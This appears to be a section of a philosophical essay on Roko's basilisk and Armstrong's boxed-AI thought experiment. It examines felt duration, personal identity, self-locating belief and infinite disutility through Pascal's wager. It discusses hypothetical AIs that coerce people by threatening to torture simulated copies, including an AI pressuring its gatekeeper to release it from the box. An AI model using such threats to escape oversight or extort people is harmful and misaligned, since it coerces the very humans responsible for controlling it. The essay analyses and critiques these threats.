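On one theory, time seems slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. But if felt duration is only a matter of how fast we think, Mogensen sees no reason why a longer felt duration should make a pain worse. Faster thinking might make the pain more or less intense, for instance by drawing attention to it or away from it, but that would be an effect of intensity rather than felt duration.

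The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a faster mind has more frames per second, so it might seem to feel more pain in the same time. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. Such a mind would have no frames, or only one, yet a minute of pain would presumably be as bad for it as for anyone else.

He then tries to rescue the frame theory. Perhaps a fast mind feels brief peaks of agony that a slower mind averages out, and the peaks are disproportionately bad. That could be true, but it gives no reason to think that a steady pain is worse in a faster mind. Or perhaps we are unconscious between frames, and a faster mind has shorter gaps. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, then closing all the gaps would make the pain worse by a factor of at most

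1 + *y*/*x*

If the gaps were as long as the frames, filling them would make pain only twice as bad. Filling them could make pain a million times worse only if we were unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. Besides, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

Mogensen thinks the appeal to how Simone's lives feel from the inside begs the question. Saying that two lives feel the same throughout requires matching the moments of one with the moments of the other. Matching them by the clock makes the lives different, and matching them by subjective time assumes what the example was supposed to prove. Allowing any matching would count too many experiences as the same. For example, two minds with almost no memory might feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. Every moment of the longer pain matches some moment of the shorter one, but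 two seconds of pain are still worse than one.

Felt duration has no good explanation yet, but that is far from showing that clock time is what counts. If it were, and an AI spread the computations for one minute of agony over a thousand years, the victim would suffer as much as someone tortured for a thousand years at normal speed, despite having time for only a minute's worth of thoughts. This is at least as hard to believe as anything that follows from counting felt duration. Mogensen suspects that neither kind of duration may matter in itself, and he admits that the intuition in favour of felt duration is "hard to shake off".

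The dispute matters far more for Armstrong's AI than for Roko's. If clock time counts and Dave takes ten minutes to switch the AI off, the copies suffer for about 57 years in total instead of three billion. A singleton has no such deadline and could run its victims at normal speed for as long as its energy lasted. The dispute also matters for the omega-point theory, because infinitely many moments of pain in the last stage of a collapsing universe would be endless if felt duration counts, even though they would soon be over by the clock.

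### Would the victim adapt?

The calculations that weighed the length of torture against its probability assumed that every month is as bad as the first. But people can get used to a great deal, and they can partly control how much pain bothers them. Mogensen mentions that attention and expectation change how much a pain hurts, and that people have learned through biofeedback to reduce its unpleasantness at will.

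Even slow adaptation could limit how bad eternal torture would be in total. If the first year were as bad as 12 months at full strength, and each later year were 10% less bad than the year before, the total could never exceed 12 / 0.1 = 120 full-strength months. At Roko's 1% probability, the punishment had to be worse than 100 such months, which would take about 17 years with adaptation instead of eight years and four months. At his later figure of 1 in 500, it had to be worse than 500 months, so even eternal torture would not be enough.

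A victim might also stop being the same person. After a million years of agony, very little of Dave's memory or character would be left. The torture would be no more acceptable, because someone would still be suffering, but Dave might have less reason to fear the later part for his own sake (assuming a copy of him is him at all).

But the torturer controls the program, so it could undo whatever changes had dulled the pain, or restore the victim to the original state every morning, which would also keep Dave's character intact. A victim who woke up each day with no memory of the day before would never know how long the torture had lasted, and would be spared the despair of knowing. The pain would still add up, though. Mogensen imagines a mind that can't remember even a second back. Two minutes of pain are surely worse for it than one, even though it can't tell the difference.

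Erasing the victim's memories each day would use energy, so the resets could not go on for ever. The AI could instead block the adaptation and leave the memories alone, but each remembered day would need more storage. Because the AI's storage is finite, a victim who suffered for ever would have forgotten almost all of the suffering.

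## Why would the torture of a copy matter to you?

A superintelligence could torture a living person without making a copy. A reader who was 30 when Roko posted the basilisk could expect to live until about 2060, and the much-quoted passage from his post mentions "current existential risk reducers" but no simulations. If the AI came much later than that, it could torture only simulated copies of those people, who would be dead and feel nothing. So why should they fear the torture while they are alive?

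You might think that the copy would be you, suspect that you are already the copy, or not want anybody to be tortured. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the basilisk depends on the belief that a simulation of you is you. The article says that Armstrong introduced the suspicion that you are already the copy in "The AI in a box boxes you", in February 2010, and that Roko did not use it five months later.

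### Is the copy you?

The philosopher Bernard Williams told two stories about torture in "The Self and the Future" (1970). In one, a machine puts person A's memories and character into person B's body, and B's into A's. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that after the swap he will give $100,000 to the person in one body and torture the person in the other, and he asks A to choose selfishly which body gets which. If A expects to wake up in B's body, he will choose the money for that body and the torture for his current one. Afterwards, the person in B's body remembers making that choice and is glad of it. It seems natural to say that A moved to B's body along with his memories.

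In the other story, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds, one step at a time, that by then you will have forgotten this warning, that you will have forgotten everything, that you will have false memories of a different life, and that these will match the life of somebody else now living. Williams thought that none of this should comfort you. Losing your mind sounds like a second misfortune on top of the pain. Yet this is the same thing that happens to A's body in the first story, with B left out. Williams never fully reconciled the two stories, though he leaned cautiously towards the view that you stay with your body.

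The basilisk threat depends on the first story's answer, because a simulated copy would have the original person's memories but no part of her body. The second story shows only that fear can outlast memories, so it leaves open whether memories alone would be enough to make the copy her. An earlier argument of Williams's is a stronger objection. If a man called Charles woke up with all the memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605, his brother Robert could wake up with them too. They could not both be Fawkes, since they are two people, and neither has the better claim, so Williams concluded that neither would be. Similarly, an AI that can make one copy of Dave can make millions, and they cannot all be Dave, so by Williams's reasoning none of them would be.

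Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined a surgeon putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. Parfit agreed that he could not be both of them and had no reason to think he was one rather than the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted that as living on, and he could not see how the survival of both halves could amount to death. He concluded that what matters is that someone in the future has enough of your memories, intentions and character. He allowed any cause to produce them, including a machine that scans you on Earth and builds a replica on Mars.

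Parfit also had an answer to the story about tomorrow's torture. That story proceeds in small steps, and you don't seem to stop existing at any of them. Parfit imagined replacing a person's cells and memories together, a few at a time, until the result was Greta Garbo at the age of 30. None of these steps seems decisive either, yet nobody would say that the original person had survived as Greta Garbo. Parfit thought that somewhere in the middle, the question "Will that be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that will happen.

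Parfit's view removes the objection about numbers, since a donor could have reason to dread what happens to each of a million copies. But it may also give her less reason to dread her own future. The connections that matter to Parfit come in degrees, and he thought it could be reasonable to care less about a future self with whom you share few of them. He even thought it defensible to say that, if he was right about identity, nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about their own future. He said that believing his theory made him care less about his own death and more about other people.

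RationalWiki suggests treating the belief that a copy is you as, in principle, an arbitrary choice that gives anyone who can copy you a lot of power over you. It argues that the threat is meaningless without that belief. This goes too far, because a person might care about the copy for other reasons, but someone who sides with Williams does have much less to fear.

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin agrees that an AI could resurrect people to hurt them only if a "copy-friendly" theory of identity is true. On this theory, all that matters is the similarity between one moment of experience and the next, and no physical process has to connect them. Turchin argues that the same theory would allow a benevolent AI to save the victims. Suppose an evil AI is torturing someone, and a benevolent AI elsewhere creates 1,000 copies of her next moment in which the pain has stopped. By his reasoning, the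 victim should expect to find herself in one of the happy copies with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

This rescue would be strange, because the evil AI's simulation would continue as before. If Bostrom is right that duplicate experiences add up, the world would contain just as much agony. But anyone who fears the basilisk because she thinks a sufficiently similar copy would be her should, by the same reasoning, take comfort from Turchin's 1,000 copies.

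### Could you already be the copy?

Someone who doesn't care what happens to copies may still worry about being one. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, tells the story of Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both are reading the same message. If Dup does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

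The Force cannot reach the moon, and Dr. Evil is perfectly selfish. But he cannot tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, since both have the same memories. This is a case of self-locating uncertainty. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider the two possibilities equally likely and surrender, because his plans are not worth the risk of torture.

The principle behind this, which Elga calls Indifference, applies only to individuals in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable. It does not require anyone to give equal weight to the idea that the world is an illusion and they are a lone brain in a vat. Elga thinks people may reasonably dismiss that sort of hypothesis even though they can't rule it out.

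He defends the principle with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and also toss a biased coin, which has a 10% chance of landing heads and does not affect the duplication. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10%.
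3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it would still be 10%.

By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al". By the third, "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al", so the two tails possibilities are equally likely. Since tails has a total probability of 90%, the rest follows:

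| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

To support the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up, with Al waking if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what the third claim describes, and Elga says that this person has learned nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, but someone with those memories was going to wake up however it landed.

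This makes complete trust in one's memories look silly, but it doesn't obviously lead to exactly 50%. Suppose Al, in the version where both wake up, is 90% confident that he is Al. Then the probability of "heads and Al" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability of "tails and duplicate" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If he learned that one of these was true, he should raise the probability of heads to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began by thinking himself equally likely to be either person, which is what Elga wanted to prove. *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (Marcoci, 2018) also rejects the argument, comparing it to the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the host opens a losing door and the player wrongly sees no advantage in switching to the other closed one.

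Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to Al putting any exact probability on who he is. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 numbers the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to put a precise probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that Al's uncertainty about who he is resembles our uncertainty about the attack, and that Elga turns mere ignorance into a precise guide to action.

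Weatherson answers the coin argument with a story about a horse race. Jane knows that Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and she knows nothing about the horses. At first, she thinks the chance that the die landed on 2 is one in six. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horses. In the same way, if only one person wakes up, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson would let Al treat both possibilities alike by giving them the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1, instead of a single number.

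Weatherson also describes a game in which Indifference seems to give the wrong odds of torture. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story and rolls again, doubling the number of new duplicates each time until a 6 comes up. Anyone who hears the story can reason that the next roll gives him a one in six chance of torture. But if the 6 comes up on the third roll, Dr. Evil tortures four of the seven Odysseuses, and he always tortures more than half of them. Indifference therefore seems to put the risk above one half. Weatherson admits that its defenders can avoid the contradiction by giving up a common rule about combining probabilities over infinitely many cases, but he finds the rule more plausible than Indifference.

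None of this makes Dr. Evil safe. If the probability that he is Dup is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, even 0.2 gives him a good reason to surrender. If it could be anywhere between 0 and 1, he has no idea how much danger he is in.

### Dave and the several million copies

If there are *N* copies and one original, the probability of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1) under Indifference. This is one half for a single copy and about 99.99997% for three million, so with three million copies Dave should be almost certain that he is inside the box.

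He can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI says it *will* create the copies. The AI also says that it will put them in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and replay everything since, so each copy would hear the same words. Elga gives an example of the same uncertainty. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of a car overnight and knows that he will wake up briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes up at 1:00, he can't tell which awakening it is, even though the second hasn't happened yet.

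A more important difference is that the Philosophy Defense Force never lies, while Dave has only the AI's word that any copies exist or will exist. Armstrong added a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, and Indifference requires something like that assumption.

A copy that thinks only of itself has every reason to give in, because it has no real box to open and refusing would bring a thousand years of torture. But the original Dave is in the same state of mind and will presumably make the same decision, which would free the AI. So even if Dave is almost certainly a copy, he still has to decide how much to care about what the original does. Armstrong later reached a similar conclusion about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, with no memory of any earlier awakening. He argued that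 the correct decision depends on how much she cares about her other copies' welfare and whether they have the same goals.

Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion for a different reason. He did not like the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar tactic, which was to vow that a future friendly AI would run a vast number of copies of the conversation and reward every copy of the person who refused.

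A reader of Roko's post is in a much better position than Dave because nobody trustworthy has told her that the copies exist. Let *q* be the probability that an AI will at some point run *N* copies of her in exactly her present state. If she follows Indifference, her probability of being one of them is

*q* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

which is always less than *q*, however many copies the AI makes. She would do worse under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of people in your situation that they contain. If *q* were one in a million before she applied it, a million copies would give her about an even chance of being one. But then anybody could make the threat more probable by adding copies to the story, unless the story became less likely just as fast.

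To exploit the reader's uncertainty about whether she is the copy, the AI would also have to simulate her reading about the basilisk and deciding how much to give, and start the torture only afterwards. If the copy woke up in agony, it would know at once that it was the copy, and the reader would know that she was not, because she is not in agony.

### The copies as hostages

Dave can care that millions of people may suffer for a thousand years each without fearing for himself, even if they don't resemble him. RationalWiki quotes an example from Mitchell Porter, in which an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a New Yorker, Tom Carmody, buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom might buy the books to spare the puppies, even though he couldn't turn out to be one of them.

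But concern for others can also be a reason to refuse. If Dave frees the AI, he puts everyone outside the box at its mercy. Three billion years of torture, shared equally among the nearly seven billion people alive in 2010, comes to about five months each. If Dave expects the AI to do anything worse than that to humanity, he should leave it in the box for other people's sake. Once free, it could also take many more hostages.

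Roko's AI punishes people for their own failure to give. Threatening to torture strangers unless donors gave would be a different threat, though it might have moved the donors Roko had in mind more than a threat against themselves, because they were altruists.

A simulated hostage only matters if it can suffer, and *A Simulacrum of Revenge* raises a puzzle about when a simulation would begin to. A djinn wants to make a man suffer over and over, so it simulates him in complete physical detail, one moment at a time. This is exhausting, so the djinn rewrites the equations to let it calculate the man's state at any moment without working through the moments in between. It then wonders how many moments it has to calculate, and whether the man would suffer a tenth as much if it calculated only a tenth of them. Perhaps the suffering was already there once the djinn had chosen the equations, before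 it calculated anything. But in that case the djinn could fill the world with joy just by imagining a slightly different equation.

The puzzle suggests that an AI could work out what a tortured person would say without anyone being tortured. Dave sees only text on a screen, so he could not tell whether anyone was being tortured. The puzzle gives us little reason to doubt that a simulation run step by step could feel pain.

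### Rebuilding a mind from old records

Torturing a particular dead person requires an accurate copy of her. RationalWiki objects that the AI would need an enormous amount of data that no longer existed, and could not recover it without reversing entropy. When a brain decays, its fine structure scatters into heat and chemicals, and many slightly different brains would leave indistinguishable traces. Even a superintelligence that drew every conclusion the surviving evidence supports would have to guess the rest.

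A brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Suppose each takes just one bit to describe. A million words of forum posts, once compressed, come to about ten million bits, or one ten-millionth of what the connections require. People's brains have a lot in common, and most of the detail may not affect who someone is, so this comparison exaggerates the problem. But if the records left unsettled only 300 independent yes-or-no facts about a person, there would be 2³⁰⁰ candidates, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

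According to RationalWiki, some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them. Death would probably destroy most of that evidence, unless somebody had preserved or scanned their brains.

Scant records make it hard to argue that the copy is you. The AI could produce someone with the donor's name, opinions and writing style, but it would have to invent most of her private memories. Parfit counted two people as strongly connected if they had at least half as many direct psychological links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. A reconstruction from forum posts would almost certainly fall short. The donor might pity the copy, much as she would pity a stranger who mistook the donor's diary for her own.

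The records would be even less adequate for making her suspect she was already a copy, because Indifference requires the copy's experiences to be indistinguishable from hers. She can think of something she never wrote down, such as the view from her childhood bedroom. A copy would probably remember a different view. Armstrong's AI has the same problem, because it knows Dave only through a text terminal.

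The AI might instead invent whole lives, and then Dave could not trust any of his memories. Elga rules this out by assuming that Dr. Evil knows of no technology for fabricating memories from scratch. So even if he is Dup, he can rely on his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil. If Dave's memories might be invented, so might everything he knows about the AI, including its honesty and its ability to make copies. He would then face the general worry that his whole world is an illusion, which Elga thinks he may dismiss.

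An AI that only wants hostages doesn't have this problem, because it can invent people and torture them. But then it would threaten the donor with the suffering of strangers, which she could no longer fear for her own sake.

Turchin proposes a way for a benevolent AI to bring back the dead without any records. It would generate every possible mind at random, with AIs in different universes sharing the work, so that everyone who had ever lived would be among them. A hostile AI could presumably do the same. But it would generate the same minds whatever the donor had done in 2010, including one with all her memories up to the moment of decision and a false memory of keeping her money. If the AI tortured every mind that remembered keeping its money, it would torture that one even if she had given everything away. Giving would not make the torture any less likely, so she would have no reason to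 give.

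## What follows if endless torture counts as infinitely bad?

If torture never ended, and the torturer kept the victim from getting used to it, its total badness would be infinite. The total could still be finite if later pain counted for less. For example, if each year counted 3% less than the one before, an eternity of torture would be only as bad as about 33 years at full weight. But it is hard to see why pain should matter less because it comes later, so suppose that endless torture is infinitely bad.

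Physics makes endless torture very doubtful, but if it counts as infinitely bad, its weight in an expected-value calculation stays infinite at any probability above zero. Halving the probability would halve that weight only if the harm were finite.

### From Pascal's God to Roko's AI

Pascal never finished his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes a description of the manuscript as two pieces of paper with "handwriting going in all directions". Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and that nobody could avoid betting on the question, because anyone who does not try to live as a believer is in effect betting against God. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets out the bet like this, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite values:

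| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₂ |
| Wager against God | *f*₁ | *f*₃ |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected values are then:

- wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₂) = ∞
- wager against God: (*p* × *f*₁) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite

The size of *p* makes no difference as long as it is above zero. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion has the same overwhelming reason to wager for God as someone who puts it at one in two.

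Heaven does all the work in this table. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, which Hájek takes to mean that hell is only finitely bad. Other readers have put −∞ in the bottom-left cell. Retellings of Roko's basilisk that feature eternal torture resemble this second version, but without the infinite reward. If giving away all her disposable income costs a donor *c*, and giving makes her completely safe, her choice looks like this:

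| | The AI comes to exist and punishes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | −*c* | −*c* |
| Keep the money | −∞ | 0 |

Giving everything has an expected value of −*c*. Keeping the money has an expected value of (*p* × −∞) + ((1 − *p*) × 0) = −∞. If the table is right, everyone who thinks the AI has any chance of existing should give everything.

The table fits the retellings better than Roko's version, since Roko did not say how long the punishment would last. Roko's case also differs from Pascal's because the donors give money to make the AI more likely to exist, whereas believing in God doesn't make God more likely to exist. If there is some chance that the AI would torture the donors anyway, their gifts might put them in more danger.

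### Why every choice ends up equally bad

Hájek argues that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if everything in Pascal's table is correct. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, you have a 50% chance of making a wager with infinite expected value, so the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. A plan to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins is equally good. Roko's lottery trick, in which a donor promises her winnings to AI research, is the same kind of gamble. If the AI offered an infinite reward for giving, a two-dollar ticket would have the same expected value as a lifetime of donations.

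Hájek further argues that whatever you do today, there is some chance you will end up wagering for God, even if you spend the day worshipping the devil. Every act therefore has infinite expected value, and Pascal's argument gives you no reason to prefer one over another.

In a reply described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley Monton argues that someone who tosses tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss again, so sooner or later she will get heads and wager for God. But another philosopher, Robertson, pointed out that she could instead roll dice with more and more sides. If she wagers for God only when she rolls a 1, and her dice have four sides, then nine, then sixteen and so on, she has only a 50% chance of ever doing it.

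Infinite punishment changes the effect of the coin toss. If a donor gives everything on heads and keeps her money on tails, tails exposes her to endless torture, so her expected value is

(½ × −*c*) + (½ × −∞) = −∞

If endless torture is infinitely bad, the coin toss is as bad as refusing, and giving everything is better than either. The coin toss therefore undermines an argument based on an infinite reward but not one based on an infinite threat. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson mention that Hájek has since used an infinitely bad damnation in a version of the wager that he considers valid.

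But this helps the threat only if giving everything is perfectly safe, and nothing is. The donor might lose her nerve next year. The AI might decide that she could have afforded more, or torture her for some reason that she never thought of. Let *r* be the chance of endless torture that remains after she has given everything. If *r* is above zero, then however small it is,

−*c* + (*r* × −∞) = −∞

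This is the negative form of Hájek's objection. Giving everything might cut the donor's risk of torture from 1% to one in a trillion, which would obviously be an improvement, but the expected value is −∞ either way. Ignoring the threat, or even spending her life trying to build an AI that will torture her, has the same expected value.

Many philosophers think that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, because no evidence could ever raise a probability of zero. On this principle, somebody who believed in the threat couldn't insist that *r* is exactly zero, since an AI that tortured its most generous donors would be perverse but not contradictory. The principle also rules out the easiest escape from the threat, which is to give endless torture itself a probability of zero, as a strict atheist might do with God. Zero times infinity counts as zero in these calculations,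 so the threat would vanish. But the case that endless torture can't happen rests on physical theories, and physicists have changed their minds about the fate of the universe before.

The problem is worse if infinite happiness is also possible. Roko's AI was going to create a world of fun and plenty, and that might last forever too. An act with some chance of infinite happiness and some chance of endless torture has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the donor cannot compare it with any other act.

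Believing that infinite value is probably nonsense doesn't help either. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that it makes sense, multiplied by infinity, brings the whole problem back. The encyclopedia calls this "Pascal's Revenge", and it affects the choice of what to have for lunch as much as whether to donate. Since some choices are plainly better than others, Hájek concludes that something must be wrong with either decision theory or this crude use of infinity.

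Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, describes a related difficulty for people who try to do as much good as possible. Many of them focus on the astronomical number of people who might live in the future because of expected-value reasoning. By the same reasoning, they should focus on infinite stakes rather than any finite number, but existing theories "start to simply break down" in some of these infinite cases.

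### The failure of continuity

The standard theory behind expected-value reasoning does not allow infinite values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, proved that anyone whose preferences follow a few rules chooses as if maximizing expected value on some scale of numbers. One of these rules, continuity, requires that if you prefer B to A and C to B, you consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.

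Hájek and Jackson explain continuity with a dial that controls the probabilities in a gamble. For the threat, the gamble is between endless torture and no loss, and the alternative is losing a dollar. At one end of the dial torture is certain, and you would much rather lose the dollar. The chance of torture falls as you turn the dial, and continuity requires a setting at which you don't mind whether you take the gamble or lose the dollar. If endless torture is infinitely bad, there is no such setting. You would rather lose the dollar even if the chance of torture were one in a trillion trillion, and you would prefer the gamble only if the chance were exactly zero.

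People often accept tiny risks of terrible things. Someone who drives across town to save a few dollars slightly raises her chance of dying in a crash, and hardly anyone thinks she is foolish. Endless torture could be an exception to continuity, but anyone who treats it as one has to say that no benefit, however large, could justify the slightest increase in its probability. Continuity doesn't limit how bad a finite harm can be, so it is compatible with torture that lasts 10⁵⁰ years or any other finite time.

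The failure of continuity explains why the threat outweighs everything else, but it does not explain the ties. Those violate a different rule, independence, which says that if you prefer one thing to another, you should still prefer it when each comes with the same chance of some third thing. Suppose a coin toss will condemn you to endless torture if it lands tails. If it lands heads, you get either $100 or nothing, whichever you chose before the toss. You should choose the $100, but both options have an expected value of −∞, so they tie. A theory could give up continuity and still favor the $100.

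### Two ways to repair the arithmetic

One repair is lexical priority, a ranking in which any amount of one thing outweighs every amount of another. Hájek imagines measuring "earthly" and "heavenly" value separately, with heavenly value always coming first. A donor who applied this idea to the threat would choose the act with the lowest probability of endless torture and consider everything else only to break a tie. She would prefer a 10% chance of endless torture to a 90% chance, as anyone should. George Schlesinger suggested a similar rule for Pascal's wager. When several acts have infinite expected value, his rule is to choose the one most likely to win the prize.

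But the donor's options would almost never carry exactly the same chance of endless torture. Nearly anything she does might change that chance by some minute amount, if only by affecting how soon somebody builds a superintelligence. If she could either rescue a hundred children from a fire or lower her chance of endless torture by one in 10¹⁰⁰, she would have to leave the children. In practice, she would never get to consider anything except the torture.

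Probabilities are also not enough if some endless torments are worse than others. Hájek considers ranking endless experiences by their average value over time. An everlasting supply of superb cognac then ranks above an everlasting supply of mediocre coffee, though both are infinitely good in total. Endless agony would likewise rank below an endless headache. But a finite period has no effect on an average over infinite time, so a billion years of agony followed by an endless headache would count as no worse than the headache alone.

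The other repair replaces ∞ with infinite numbers better suited to arithmetic. In the 1970s the mathematician John Conway described the surreal numbers, which include all the ordinary numbers and also infinite ones such as ω (omega), which is larger than every whole number. Unlike ∞, ω changes under arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger. The surreal numbers also include infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) builds a decision theory on these numbers.

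Let endless torture have a value of −ω, and suppose that giving everything lowers its probability from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. The expected values are roughly:

- keep the money: −2ω/10¹²
- toss a coin to decide: −1.5ω/10¹² − *c*/2
- give everything: −ω/10¹² − *c*

The three options no longer tie. Giving everything is best, because it saves ω/10¹², which is infinite and therefore larger than any finite *c*.

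Surreal numbers make probabilities comparable again, but the donor must still give up any finite amount of value for a tiny reduction in risk. She can avoid this only if her probability is infinitesimal. If she puts her chance of endless torture at 1,000/ω, the expected disvalue is exactly 1,000, and she should keep her money if it is worth more to her than that. Infinitesimals also restore a version of continuity. Probabilities can now lie between zero and every positive real number, and a 1/ω chance of torture is exactly as bad as losing one unit of value.

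An infinitesimal probability seems hard to justify, though. Hájek discusses spreading one's belief evenly over infinitely many possible gods, which would give each an infinitesimal probability. Even that might not be small enough, since a probability of 1/√ω gives an expected disvalue of √ω, which is still infinite. No evidence about future AIs could settle whether the probability should be 1/ω, 1/√ω or an ordinary number such as one in 10¹⁰⁰.

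Surreal numbers create a further problem for Pascal, who thought that nothing could be better than salvation. If salvation is worth ω, something worth ω² would be infinitely better. An AI's threat doesn't depend on any such belief, but a rival could threaten something worse. Torturing infinitely many copies of a person forever might have a value of −ω², and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would be worse than the certainty of −ω.

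Hájek also shows how Pascal could do without infinity. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so there is a smallest positive probability that anyone among them assigns to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would persuade even the person who assigns it. An AI could likewise threaten a huge but finite punishment and avoid the problems with infinite numbers, but it would still have to compete with other AIs.

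### Rival AIs

Pascal considered only two possibilities, one God or none. Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", which philosophers now call the many-gods objection. New gods are easy to invent, and James Cargile imagined one for every real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* more than doing anything else.

New AIs are just as easy to invent. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could postulate an opposing AI as reasonably as Roko had postulated his. Say that AI A tortures people who did not help to create it, and that AI B tortures people who helped A. A donor might estimate her chances of endless torture, in trillionths, as follows:

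| | Torture by A | Torture by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Obey A | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Obeying A halves the risk from A but triples the risk from B, so her total risk rises from three to four in a trillion. If she values endless torture at −∞, obeying and refusing have the same expected value. If she uses lexical priority, or gives both tortures the same surreal value, she should refuse, which also lets her keep her money.

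Small changes to the numbers reverse the answer. If obeying A raised the danger from B to only 1.5, the total would fall to 2.5 and she should obey. With the original numbers, she should also obey if A's torture had a surreal disvalue three times as large as B's. Chen and Rubio reach a similar conclusion about Pascal's wager. When there are several possible gods, the best choice depends on how probable you think each one is, so the wager is not compelling for everyone who gives God some chance of existing.

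In a 2020 tweet cited in RationalWiki's article, Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the many-gods objection refutes both.

The usual reply is that some rivals are more probable than others. Defenders of Pascal have argued that Cargile's gods have no tradition behind them, or that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than an eccentric one. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues instead that some people are blameless for ignoring every religion but one when they face the wager. This leads to several Pascals, including Jewish, Christian and Muslim ones, who would presumably bet on different religions.

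In *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter makes the corresponding point about AIs, that some kinds are far more likely than others. People will build AIs to do something useful rather than pick them at random from all possible minds, almost none of which would do anything useful. The user who started the discussion replies that even an AI built for a useful purpose might end up punishing people for obeying the original basilisk.

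The commenter is right that the probabilities are uneven, so nobody can assume that the threats from A and B cancel out. A's fame might also give it an advantage, because an acausal threat works only on people who foresee it, and far more people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of an AI that punishes the basilisk's followers. But A being more probable is not enough reason to obey it. In the table, A starts out twice as dangerous as B, and obeying A is still a mistake. The donor needs to know how much her obedience would change each probability, and B has much more reason to torture her if she helps A.

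The same LessWrong discussion raises the possibility that the AIs would not be rivals. Almost any AI would benefit from donations to AI research, so they might all want to punish people who did not give. But if the first superintelligence became a singleton, money that helped one AI arrive first would make the others less likely to exist. The singleton might also be like AM, which hates humanity for having created it. RationalWiki's article suggests that anyone worried about such an AI should try to stop people from developing AI.

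## How should an enormous harm with a tiny probability be weighed?

An AI's threat of finite torture avoids the problems with infinity, but it can still dominate an expected-value calculation, because the harm can be large enough to outweigh any doubt about the threat. Three years before Roko's post, Yudkowsky described this problem in a story about a mugger.

### Pascal's mugging

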